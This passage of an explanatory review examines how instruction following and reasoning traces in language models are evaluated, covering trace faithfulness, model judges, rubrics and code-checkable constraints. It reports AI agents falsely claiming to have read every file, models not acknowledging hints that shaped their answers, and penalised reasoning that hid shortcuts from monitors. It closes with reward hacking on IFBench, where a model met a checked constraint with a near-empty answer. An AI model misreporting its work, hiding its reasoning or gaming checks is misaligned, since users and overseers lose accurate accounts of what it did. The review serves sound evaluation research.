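Shin also argues that nobody can detect this gap from text alone, whether a person or any future model. The argument rests on the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. Let B be whether the model followed the procedure, Y the text it wrote, and f(Y) a reader's verdict based only on that text. Then

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

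where I is mutual information, the measure that ExpressivityBench used to score guesses about tone. In words, no analysis of a text can reveal more about the process than the text contains.

The inequality doesn't limit how much information the text contains about who complied, and it holds in both of the following cases. First, suppose 50 of 100 agents follow the procedure, and all 100 write "I have read each file individually." The text then contains no information about who complied, so no auditor can do better than guess. Now suppose 40 of the 50 agents that complied quote a detail from every file, and only 10 of the other 50 do. An auditor who looks for these details will be right about 80% of the agents.

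To get from the inequality to undetectability, Shin considers only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, B − E[B | Y], where E[B | Y] is the best prediction from the text. Shin assumes that this remainder is statistically independent of the text. In the example with details, the best prediction is 0.8 for a report that has them and 0.2 for one that doesn't, so the remainder is 0.2 or −0.8 in the first case and 0.8 or −0.2 in the second. The assumption is false because the remainder's possible values depend on the text.

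The theorem is correct under its assumption. But for any yes-or-no behaviour, that assumption can hold only if the text either gives no information about compliance or settles every case. It therefore excludes every situation where an auditor could learn something from the text without being certain.

How much information real reports contain is an empirical question, and Shin's evidence on it is limited. Nine people without special expertise read the text of 29 items and sorted them into genuine, false and partial compliance. They agreed with each other only slightly (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement). The agent had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority of readers recognised none of them. Shin presents this as confirmation of the theorem. But people guessing at random among three categories would get about 5 of the 15 right, so a score of zero suggests that the readers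 shared a bias against believing the agent.

Six models did the same task. They averaged between 40% and 53%, and the best reached 60%. An auditor that called every item compliant would be right in 15 of 29 cases, or 52%, and only the best model beat that, by about two items. The averages were all above the 33% expected from random guessing, but that baseline is too low to show that the texts contained information, which would contradict the strong reading of the theorem. The results therefore show neither that reports are uninformative nor that auditors can learn much from them.

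Shin's practical advice is sound anyway. A program that read the logs matched human reference labels at least 95% of the time, so an auditor has little reason to guess from the text when a log is available.

### Instructions about the form of the trace

An instruction such as "Reason in French" applies to the reasoning trace, which is text, so code can check it about as well as it can check an answer, provided that the developer lets users see the trace. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models and left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because neither company's API provided the traces the study needed.

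Each of the 300 test items combines a question, mostly about mathematics or science, with one of six instructions for the reasoning trace. The model must reason in a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals or avoid commas. The checker uses simple text rules for all of these except language, which it identifies with a trained classifier because rules were not accurate enough.

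On average, the traces followed the instruction 15.6% of the time. When Kwon and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning in the visible answer instead, under the same rules, compliance was 57.3%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied 25.0% of the time in the trace and 78.7% in the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning, but its trace began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words," which already exceeded the limit.

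The averages combine very different results for different instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every model did so at least 27% of the time. No model produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. The researchers set the word limit at a length that about a fifth of traces would meet without any instruction, so a score of 20% on that instruction could mean that the model ignored it.

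Models also complied less on harder questions, where a short or readable trace would be most useful. Pointing out the mistake and asking again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. Part of that gain came from the word limit, because models often wrote less on the second attempt.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four Qwen 3 models, though these are small and date from 2025. The researchers applied IFEval's checks to traces as well as answers. The models followed 34% to 39% of the instructions in their traces and 70% to 90% in their answers. The researchers wanted to stop private information from leaking through traces, which attackers can sometimes extract even when the developer hides them.

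Training helped a lot. The version of the 8-billion-parameter model that best controlled its trace followed 76% of instructions in the trace, but its compliance in the answer fell from 87% to 47%. Puerto and colleagues restored compliance in the answer to 86% by switching between two sets of trained adjustments, one for the trace and one for the answer. So the low scores in ReasonIF are not a permanent limit, and current models may do much better.

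Controlling a model's trace can make its answers worse. After Kwon and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions in its trace, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that making models think in a chosen language also reduced their accuracy. The language itself seems to matter, since models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) usually answered more accurately when researchers translated their Swahili or Telugu traces into English and gave them the translations. A landlord who wants to read the reasoning in his own language may therefore get more wrong answers.

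All of these tests concern form. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are easy to verify, and they leave to future work instructions without a clear answer, such as one to use an academic tone. Puerto and colleagues included training examples that told the model to reason by deduction or by elimination, but they tested only instructions that code can check.

To make those training examples, they took traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had worked on a problem and had another model rewrite them to fit an instruction such as "use deductive reasoning". They then attached the original answer, so the reasoning in each example was restyled after the answer already existed. A model trained this way might learn to reason deductively, or it might learn to make its traces look deductive, and a checker that reads the trace would pass both. Google reported a related problem in October 2026.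 Penalising a model's written reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often, but this did not show that the model took fewer.

### Three openings on the page

Suppose the landlord's model writes three openings in its trace, rejects one as cold and another as long-winded, and uses the third. A program can count the openings if the model labels them. A model judge can confirm that the trace includes a reason for each rejection.

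Judges can recognise quite subtle habits in a trace. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe and label the reasoning patterns of 12 open models, such as going round in circles or checking whether a method suits the problem. When two models differed substantially, a simple classifier using only those labels could identify which one had written a trace with 80% to 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that the patterns are in the text, but it doesn't show whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

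The landlord's model could have picked its final opening before it wrote the other two, and the trace would look the same. Researchers distinguish between a *valid* trace, whose steps support the answer, and a *faithful* one, which reflects what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a faithful trace can still be wrong.

Suppose the landlord asks for the opening with the fewest words. If the model miscounts and so picks the wrong one, its trace is faithful but invalid. The trace is valid but unfaithful if the model picks an opening out of habit and then counts the words correctly to justify the choice.

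For some tasks, code can check whether a reasoning trace is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school arithmetic, where each step is either right or wrong, to examine whether the traces that accompany correct answers derive them. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, and many training methods reward traces only for ending in the right answer. But a model's choice of a calm opening can't be derived this way, and even a perfect derivation would not show that the model had used it.

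### When does the model make up its mind?

One way to test whether a comparison matters is to interrupt it. Researchers cut a trace off after step i, make the model answer at once, and estimate

pᵢ = the probability of the final answer, given the prompt and the first i steps.

If pᵢ jumps from 0.3 to 0.95 at step 4 and stays there through step 12, the last eight steps had almost no effect on the answer.

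*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked this probability in three families of models on four reasoning tasks. The answer typically became fixed after a single pivotal step. The models often went on to express doubts and check their work, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed. A small program that read the models' internal activity could detect when the answer became fixed, and stopping there shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

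*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer internally at a different point from where the trace stated it. In the most common mismatch, the trace kept reasoning after the model had settled on its answer. The study's measure may miss beliefs that the model stores in more complicated ways, so it can't always give the exact moment an answer forms. Still, both studies found that much of the checking and hesitation in a trace can come after the answer is fixed.

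The steps before that point did affect the answer, which is important for the landlord. But the studies show that a reader can't tell from a trace's wording which steps affected the answer.

The same test could be run on the letter. The landlord's software would stop the trace after the three openings, before any comparison, and make the model choose immediately. If the model picks the second opening 96 times over 100 repetitions, and 97 times when it can finish its comparison, the written comparison evidently made almost no difference to the choice.

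But the model may still have weighed the openings. It could have compared them internally while writing them, or the second could be so much better that any comparison would favour it. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change something and see whether the choice changes too.

### Editing the reasons

The landlord's software could edit the trace so that it describes the second opening as cold and the third as calm, then let the model continue. If the model still uses the second opening, the stated reasons probably had little influence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives the general rule that when answers barely change after the trace is edited, the trace is weak evidence about what produced them.

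Traces can influence answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used questions to which three models almost always gave an answer containing a particular element, then inserted a hint against that element into the trace. With the hint, two Qwen models included the element less than 15% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% of its answers after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one. As the title indicates, the models also did not acknowledge the influence.

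This shows that text in a trace can change an answer, but not that the reasons a model normally writes for itself determine its answer. An inserted hint is also a fairly direct instruction, and models may follow it for the same reason they follow a prompt.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct solutions to school mathematics problems but replaced the final answer in each with a wrong one. A model that relied on the steps should have given the correct answer.

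| Model | Gave the correct answer | Copied the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 48% |

Mistral 7B got every problem right when the last line was correct too. It seems to have copied the last line both times and made little use of the steps.

An experimenter who corrupts a whole trace, including its conclusion, might therefore infer that the model depends on its reasoning when it depends only on the final sentence. In the landlord's case, the software should change the reasons and leave out any sentence such as "So I'll use the third". If it leaves that sentence in, a switch to the third opening is very weak evidence that the model relied on the reasons.

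Developers may be able to make traces more faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* describes training methods that penalise a model if its answer stays the same when someone changes its stated reasons. This training encourages the model, to some degree, to rely on what it writes. The landlord would still need to test whether it does, but few users can edit the trace of a commercial model.

### Changing the problem instead

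Anyone can test a model's traces by changing the prompt, though, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the landlord adds a remark that his sister prefers the second opening, and the model starts choosing the second much more often. If calmness is still the only reason given in its traces, they leave out something that affected the choice. This test can only find influences that the tester thought to try.

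Changing the problem can also expose a model that has abandoned the method it was supposed to use. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked models to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots on it in order. They wound the spiral more tightly without changing the line's length, which brought neighbouring turns closer together. People still got 98.6% of the tightest spirals right.

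On loose spirals, the models' traces described following the line from dot to dot. On tight ones, the traces increasingly described geometric methods. GPT-5.4 tried to divide the spiral into rings, and Kimi K3 estimated the centre and sorted the dots by their distance from it. Hong and colleagues then gave the models explicit step-by-step instructions for following the line, including some that the models had written themselves. The traces still shifted to geometry as the spirals got tighter.

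Using geometry sometimes helped. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, so a user who saw only the list of dots might have assumed that the model had followed the line. The trace was better evidence of the method than the answer was. When a trace describes the wrong method, it is fairly good evidence that the model didn't follow the instruction, because nothing in the prompt would have led it to describe that method. A description of the right method is weaker evidence that the model used it, since the model may be repeating the prompt. Hong and colleagues also treat the traces of closed models as evidence of behaviour, not of what happens inside the models.

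### Putting the choice in the log

The landlord can get better evidence by splitting the work into separate calls. His software makes three calls to the model, each for one opening. A fourth call gives the model the three openings in random order, and the model returns the number of the one to use. The log then shows that all three openings existed before the model chose one, which a single trace cannot prove.

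He can also test the fourth call on its own. If it always picks the first opening, however the software shuffles them, it isn't comparing them. If it picks the same opening wherever it appears, and stops picking it when he replaces it with a rude version, what the openings say affects the choice.

Some people would call that weighing, while others would also want the model to set out the advantages of each opening and be ready to change its mind. More data won't settle this, because they disagree about what the word means. The test also describes what the model does over many runs, so the landlord has to assume that the model chose in its usual way for the one letter that goes to the tenants.

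## How far do people and model judges agree where code cannot decide?

People disagree about "calm" and "apologetic" as well as about "weighing". How often they disagree is a rough measure of how determinate an instruction is. If two careful tenants with the same facts reach opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 letters, those 30 probably have no fixed answer for a program, a model judge or a third tenant to find. The measure is rough because a tired reader can miss something and two readers can make the same mistake.

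### Correcting for luck

Two people who mark nearly everything as "followed" will agree most of the time even if they read nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed items at random but kept their actual proportion of passes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

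Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, had two people separately judge whether responses followed each constraint in a prompt. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Those two figures imply that each person marked about 86% of the constraints as followed. People who did that at random would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, so

κ = (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.67.

Most of the easy agreement is about constraints the response followed. If each person marked 14% of constraints as broken and they disagreed on 8%, they both marked the same 10% or so as broken. So when one person marked a constraint as broken, the other did too only about 71% of the time.

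Reviewers later agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time. Because 74.6% of constraints in the final dataset count as followed, chance agreement would be 62%, which gives a kappa of 0.87. But the reviewers could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so their agreement wasn't independent.

Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, especially if the judge rarely objects. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check feedback on faulty computer programs. The models accepted at least 96% of the correct feedback but rejected at most 25% of the incorrect feedback. If a judge with rates of 96% and 25% checked constraints of which 85% were followed, it would be right about 85% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.27.

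### Twenty-two judges and a human baseline

Wen and colleagues released IF-RewardBench in March 2026 to test how well model judges assess instruction following. It has 842 instructions, drawn from 14 existing benchmarks, real users' requests and requests that a model had made more complex. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses, and the researchers kept 6,011 of them. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more.

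The judges decided whether each response followed each constraint, and the number of passes gave their ranking. Wen and colleagues compared it with the human ranking using Kendall's correlation, which apart from an adjustment for ties is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A new group of people did the same task to provide a human baseline. The table also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1.

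| Judge | F1 on followed constraints | F1 on broken constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.089 |

Without ties, 0.609 would mean ordering about 80% of pairs correctly, and 0.755 about 88%. The best judges recognise followed constraints almost as well as people do, so their weakness is mainly in finding violations, which people aren't very good at either.

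The judges did worse when they had to compare whole responses without a list of constraints, and the best scored 0.513. Eight of the 22 judges were reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses, and all eight scored below 0.14 on this task.

Model judges did best on numbers and formats. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on what Wen and colleagues call situation constraints, such as answering as an elderly person whose memories are confused and fragmented. They also did worse on instructions with sequential steps or a choice between branches than on simple ones.

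The human agreement figures probably overstate how clearly people can judge the hardest kinds of instruction. Wen and colleagues removed instructions with ambiguous constraints before anyone judged a response, so even the kappa of 0.67 excludes those. They then kept a pair of responses only if two people agreed that its ranking was correct and unambiguous, which left 71.2% of the pairs. Some discarded pairs had other problems, such as a lower-ranked response that was better written. This filtering is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it is more likely to remove borderline cases for an instruction such as "sound calm" than for "use five bullet points".

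### Newer judges

All 22 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have done about as well as people on clearly written criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a model's output, which was either a research report or the record of a coding session. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones, so a judge that always says yes scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the research reports, and people scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding sessions, and people scored 90.5%.

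If anything, this comparison favours the people. Two groups of annotators set the correct answers, with a further check only where they differed, so a mistake that both groups made counted as correct. However, Peng and colleagues had first removed criteria that depended on personal preference, missing information or several conditions at once. One was a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to judge it by. The result therefore shows that the best model judges can match people on criteria that have a definite answer, but not whether they can do so on other criteria.

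*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allowed a third answer, "partial", when a response only partly met a constraint. Five commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label for 77.5% to 85.8% of 653 constraints. But the right label was "yes" for 555 of them, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 85.0%. The judges were far less accurate on the partial cases than on the others, and most judges labelled more of the partial cases "yes" than "partial".

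Three people separately labelled a tenth of Lee and colleagues' instructions and agreed closely, with a group kappa of 0.88. So the constraints that the judges got wrong on this test probably did have correct answers. People who had the same written guidelines shared a standard for "partly", and the judges applied a more generous one.

The choice of judge can therefore greatly change a benchmark's results. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) had three judges score the same responses from one small model. GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When the judges considered each criterion separately and gave their reasons first, the scores ranged only from 62% to 74%.

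Three of the four judges that Pan and colleagues examined by type did slightly or considerably better on style and tone than overall, which gives some reason to doubt that tone is unusually hard to judge. Three also did worse than their average on the role a model had to play. But language models supplied most of the reference answers, and the researchers discarded a case if the last two models to review it disagreed. That would remove many cases that readers judge differently, such as a letter that only some find apologetic. People agreed with 85% of the 160 reference answers they checked, so small differences between judges are also hard to interpret.

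### Running the same judge again

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same output, which is why ComplexBench scores can vary by up to 2% when the outputs haven't changed. Zhou and Shbita also report that switching between the English and Chinese versions of the test changes scores by 2% to 4%.

A 2% change in the total can hide many more changes in individual verdicts, because a false pass on one run may cancel a false fail on another. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times and measured the share of constraints on which its verdict changed at least once. This share was 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Letting Haiku reason made it slightly more accurate but raised its share to 14.1%.

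*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared model judges with human ratings of 300 responses and found that a judge can be very stable and still show limited agreement with people. Many judges are now quite stable. *Rubricon* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

### What a rubric settles

A *rubric* replaces one broad question with a list of narrower ones. For "apologetic", the landlord might ask:

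- Does the letter apologise in the landlord's own name?
- Does it acknowledge the trouble that the shut-off will cause?
- Does it avoid blaming the tenants?

Two tenants would probably agree on these narrow questions more often than on whether the letter is apologetic. Narrow questions also help model judges. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 gave reasons for its answers in both setups, and its balanced accuracy was 70.4% when it answered a whole list of questions at once and 82.2% when it answered them one at a time.

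AdvancedIF, from He and colleagues in November 2025, uses rubrics of this kind. It has 1,645 dialogues, some with several turns or standing instructions from a developer. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote up to 20 criteria for it, which helps because nobody knows better what the instruction meant. Other people then reviewed the criteria. The experts avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, so AdvancedIF, like IF-RewardBench, leaves out some of the hardest cases.

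To build a judge for use in training, He and colleagues trained a model on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people, measured as an average F1 score, from 0.515 to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini, which judges responses on the benchmark itself, scored 0.723. F1 scores are not percentages of agreement and can't be compared with a kappa, but these suggest a fair number of errors. Errors matter more here because a response passes only if it meets every criterion, and the dialogues with standing instructions have 9.8 criteria on average. Small errors add up, as they do in factuality checks. If a judge independently misjudged 3% of satisfied criteria, a perfect response with ten criteria would fail about 26% of the time.

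Experts can also reduce a vague criterion to its measurable part. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the response had to describe hikes in the Ozarks, with "1-3 brief paragraphs" about each. The expert passed the response because it had two paragraphs per hike, which doesn't show that the paragraphs were brief.

### What splitting leaves out

The landlord's three questions are a stipulated test, so a letter could pass all three and still read as a brush-off. Some of the extra agreement comes from asking the judges a different question.

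Separate criteria can also miss how the parts of a letter work together. Suppose the opening is calm but the ending apologises so desperately that tenants wonder what else is wrong. One judge finds a calm passage, another finds an apology, and the letter passes both criteria. The landlord could add a question about the letter as a whole, but this would require the broad judgment he was trying to avoid.

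A list made only from the words of the request also leaves out what the user took for granted. The landlord, for example, never said that the letter shouldn't insult anyone. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) treat criteria for such unstated expectations as a separate type. People have to guess what the user expects, and their guesses differ.

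Even experts with the same materials write different rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders independently wrote rubrics for the same questions about business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. They may have differed more in substance, since rubrics of equal length can contain different criteria. When researchers give everyone the same rubric, they measure agreement on the verdicts but not on what the rubric should contain.

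### Readers who change their minds

The landlord might not know his own criteria until he has read some letters. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this problem *criteria drift*. In the study, nine people who built software with language models set up checks for a simple task. A model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

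As the participants graded the results, five of the nine reinterpreted existing criteria and wanted to add new ones for kinds of failure they hadn't expected. Two at first failed any result that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to an output he didn't think was bad, to be consistent with his earlier grades.

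Participants also disagreed about the rule on hashtags, which looks easy to check by code. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to ignore Nike, while another accepted "Nike" without the #. Both got the same program, which searched for the # character and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The program had no bug, and more grades would not have helped, because the two participants had used the same words for different rules.

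A study of nine volunteers who spent up to 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool can't show how common it is for criteria to drift, and some of the volunteers might have settled on stable criteria with more time. But Hart and Waismann would have expected drift when people apply general words to unforeseen cases.

Later researchers have built on the finding. *RubricCraft* (2026) generates several attempts at a task and derives criteria from their differences, so the criteria are based on real outputs from the start. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist for people who report results from model judges. It includes questions about whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. A further precaution is to regrade earlier outputs whenever a criterion changes. Otherwise, the human verdicts used to test a judge will mix two standards, and a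 judge that consistently applies one of them will seem to make mistakes.

### Noise or different standards?

Researchers can treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer and reduce it by asking more people. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Researchers can also treat disagreement as a real difference between readers, in which case a majority vote only shows which standard is more popular. If 60% of tenants find a letter apologetic and 40% don't, a vote of enough tenants will almost always return "apologetic", and that label won't record that 40% disagreed.

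Some studies find that model judges often agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three models applied criteria to research reports. The average kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst, and 0.622 between two analysts.

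A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, either by making fewer errors or by ignoring the minority's standard. If each person is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two people agree on 82% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. If nobody makes errors but 70% of people hold one standard and 30% hold another, two random people agree 58% of the time where the standards conflict (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always follows the majority agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

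Models and people tend to have trouble with the same items. The three models in *FinResearchBench II* split on 616 of 4,052 items, and the analysts also split on 60.2% of those, compared with about 28% of items overall. The 28% is inferred from the analysts' average agreement of 81.1%, assuming all the verdicts were yes or no. The items that divide both groups may lack a fixed answer, or they may just be difficult. Either way, a split among judges is a simple way to flag items that a person should check.

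Repeated judging also helps separate noise from different standards, because it reduces only the noise. Wen and colleagues had GLM-4.6 judge each constraint several times and took the majority verdict. Its ranking correlation rose from 0.422 with one run to 0.484 with five, but was no higher with nine (0.480). So some of its errors were random, but most of the gap to the human score of 0.755 remained.

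Sometimes researchers can identify the different standards that cause such a gap. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found weak agreement between a model judge and people on instruction following. In 176 cases, the people rated the text as only weakly connected to the instruction, while the judge rated it as strongly connected. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the text began by defining what a belief is. The judge accepted this as relevant, but the people thought it failed to follow the instruction. Once these cases were accounted for, agreement was close to that on the other qualities tested.

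Wen and colleagues found another such difference in prompts where a developer's standing instructions conflicted with the user's. In one, the developer required three bullet points and the user asked for five. The benchmark gives priority to the developer, but many judges preferred the response that followed the user, and most did worse than chance on prompts of this kind. A program could count the bullet points, but the judges' mistake, by the benchmark's standard, was applying the wrong instruction.

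People also disagree for different reasons, sometimes because one of them is wrong and sometimes because they want different things. The specialists who checked research reports for the DeepFact benchmark became much more accurate after they reviewed more evidence, so much of their initial disagreement with the right answers was error. More evidence would not settle a disagreement between two tenants who want different things from a calm letter.

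Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three causes of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people read the question, lapses of attention, and having to choose one answer when more than one seems reasonable. The last is easy to overlook. Here are two invented groups of 100 tenants who read the same letter:

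| | Only "apologetic" is reasonable | Only "not apologetic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 say yes, 40 say no |
| Group B | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 say yes, 40 say no |

The 80 undecided tenants in group B split evenly when they have to choose, so an ordinary survey gives identical results for the two groups, although 40 tenants in group A reject the letter and nobody in group B does. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people select every answer they find reasonable, which would show the difference.

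This can change which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model that scored best on the usual measures of agreement performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for these effects. Toxicity is a particularly contested category, so the gap might be smaller for most instructions.

The landlord can resolve some disagreements because the instruction is his. He can grade 20 letters, write down why he rejected some of them, and test whether a judge reproduces his verdicts on 20 more. This would give the judge a definite standard, though the tenants may not share it. The builder of a public benchmark can't decide for her readers what "apologetic" means, but she can ask a sample of them whether they would accept each letter and have judges predict the share who would. She can check those predictions even when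 readers disagree.

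## What is lost when tests and training keep to what code can check?

Having people judge every response is slow, and model judges make mistakes, so many developers test and train models only on constraints that code can check. How much this leaves out depends on what people ask models to do.

### What people ask for

In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real requests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare language models. They kept English requests that set conditions for the answer, leaving out those that asked for code or needed more context. A language model then split each request into separate constraints. The benchmark has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 constraints, about 3.3 per task.

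The researchers had a language model sort the constraints into eight classes, using a prompt with five examples of each. The last column shows how many of those five a program could check.

| Class | What it governs | Example | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | What the text must mention or leave out | End with a call to action | 1 of 5 |
| Focus or emphasis | What should get the most attention | Focus on a policy's economic effects | 0 of 5 |
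| Style and tone | The manner of writing | Write like Ernest Hemingway | 0 of 5 |
| Persona and role | Who is speaking | Answer as a grumpy old man | 0 of 5 |
| Quality | Accuracy, coherence, completeness | Cover all the key details | 0 of 5 |
| Editing | How to change a supplied text | Shorten every sentence to five words | 1 of 5 |
| Format and structure | Layout and order | Make a numbered list of steps | 1 of 5 |
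| Length | Words, sentences or characters | Use at most 150 words | 5 of 5 |

That makes 8 of 40 examples, or 20%. The count involves some judgment. It includes a ban on naming a competitor's brand, because someone could give the program the name, but not a ban on the passive voice. Another three examples, all about format, are partly checkable. One asks for five paragraphs, each about a different aspect of the subject, and a program can count the paragraphs but not the aspects. With these three, the share is 28%.

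The estimate assumes that the examples are typical of their classes and that the classes are equally large. But "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis" are the most common classes. If each made up a quarter of all constraints and the other six classes shared the rest equally, the estimate would fall from 20% to 17%. The examples may also not be typical. If half of the "include or avoid" constraints simply required or banned certain words, instead of one in five, that 17% would rise to 24%.

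The paper's appendix also prints some of the real tasks. Six of them contain 18 constraints, and code could check about 6 of those. One user wanted a 16-line poem about a puppy that mentions its black spots and includes two lines of dialogue from its new family. A program can count the lines but can't tell who is speaking. Another user wanted a yoga coach's encouraging advice about three mistakes in a pose, and code can check none of the five constraints. Across what these users asked for, code can check perhaps a sixth to a third. The landlord's prompt, with one checkable constraint in seven, is just below that range.

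Code can fully check a much smaller share of requests than of individual constraints. If it can check a quarter of constraints, and the constraints in a request are independent, it can check all three constraints in about one in 64 typical requests. The true figure is probably higher, because some users ask only about length and layout. One user asked for a study plan with exactly four courses per semester, all from a given list and with prerequisites first, and a program could check nearly all of that.

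The share can also be higher for other kinds of work. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tested how well models keep to a brief while developing ideas over several turns, 104 of 234 hard constraints (44.4%) included a number that a program could test, such as a cap on a budget. But testing the number may not show whether the constraint was met, because a proposal can state the right budget and then describe a plan that would exceed it. The programs flagged 0.5% of the cases they checked, while a model judge marked 3.9% as not satisfied. The judge also counted constraints that a proposal had stretched without breaking, and it may have made mistakes.

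Constraints on meaning are also common in prompts for AI agents. In the prompts that Qi and colleagues collected for AgentIF, these constraints outnumbered constraints on format and on the use of tools.

### Full marks for five numbers

A test that covers only part of what people ask for can still measure that part well. But a model can satisfy every constraint that code checks without doing what the user asked.

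Zhou and Shbita tested a program that outputs the same string, such as "AAA", for every prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its points came mainly from constraints such as length and letter frequency. For example, the string is shorter than any word limit.

OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to follow instructions, so the comparison mostly shows that a model without such training can score well above zero on IFEval. No fixed string could get a high score, because many prompts require particular words or formats.

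However, a capable model can adapt its output to each constraint and still give an almost empty answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested leading models on IFBench, a successor to IFEval that adds checkable constraints to ordinary requests. Programs checked the constraints, and three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

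Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models compared were able to answer the requests, since they got high ratings when given the requests alone. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the drop was largest for the models with the highest constraint scores.

In the paper's main example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the researchers added a constraint that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench counts this as a success because it contains five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00.

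Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a user adds constraints. A 50-word answer can't be as thorough as a 500-word one. The judges also compared each response only with the request, leaving out the constraints, so a model that ignored the constraint and wrote a long, helpful answer would get a high rating for quality and a low score for constraints. That could produce part of the pattern even if no model gave empty answers. But the need to meet a constraint doesn't excuse the response with five numbers, because a full explanation can also contain exactly five numbers.

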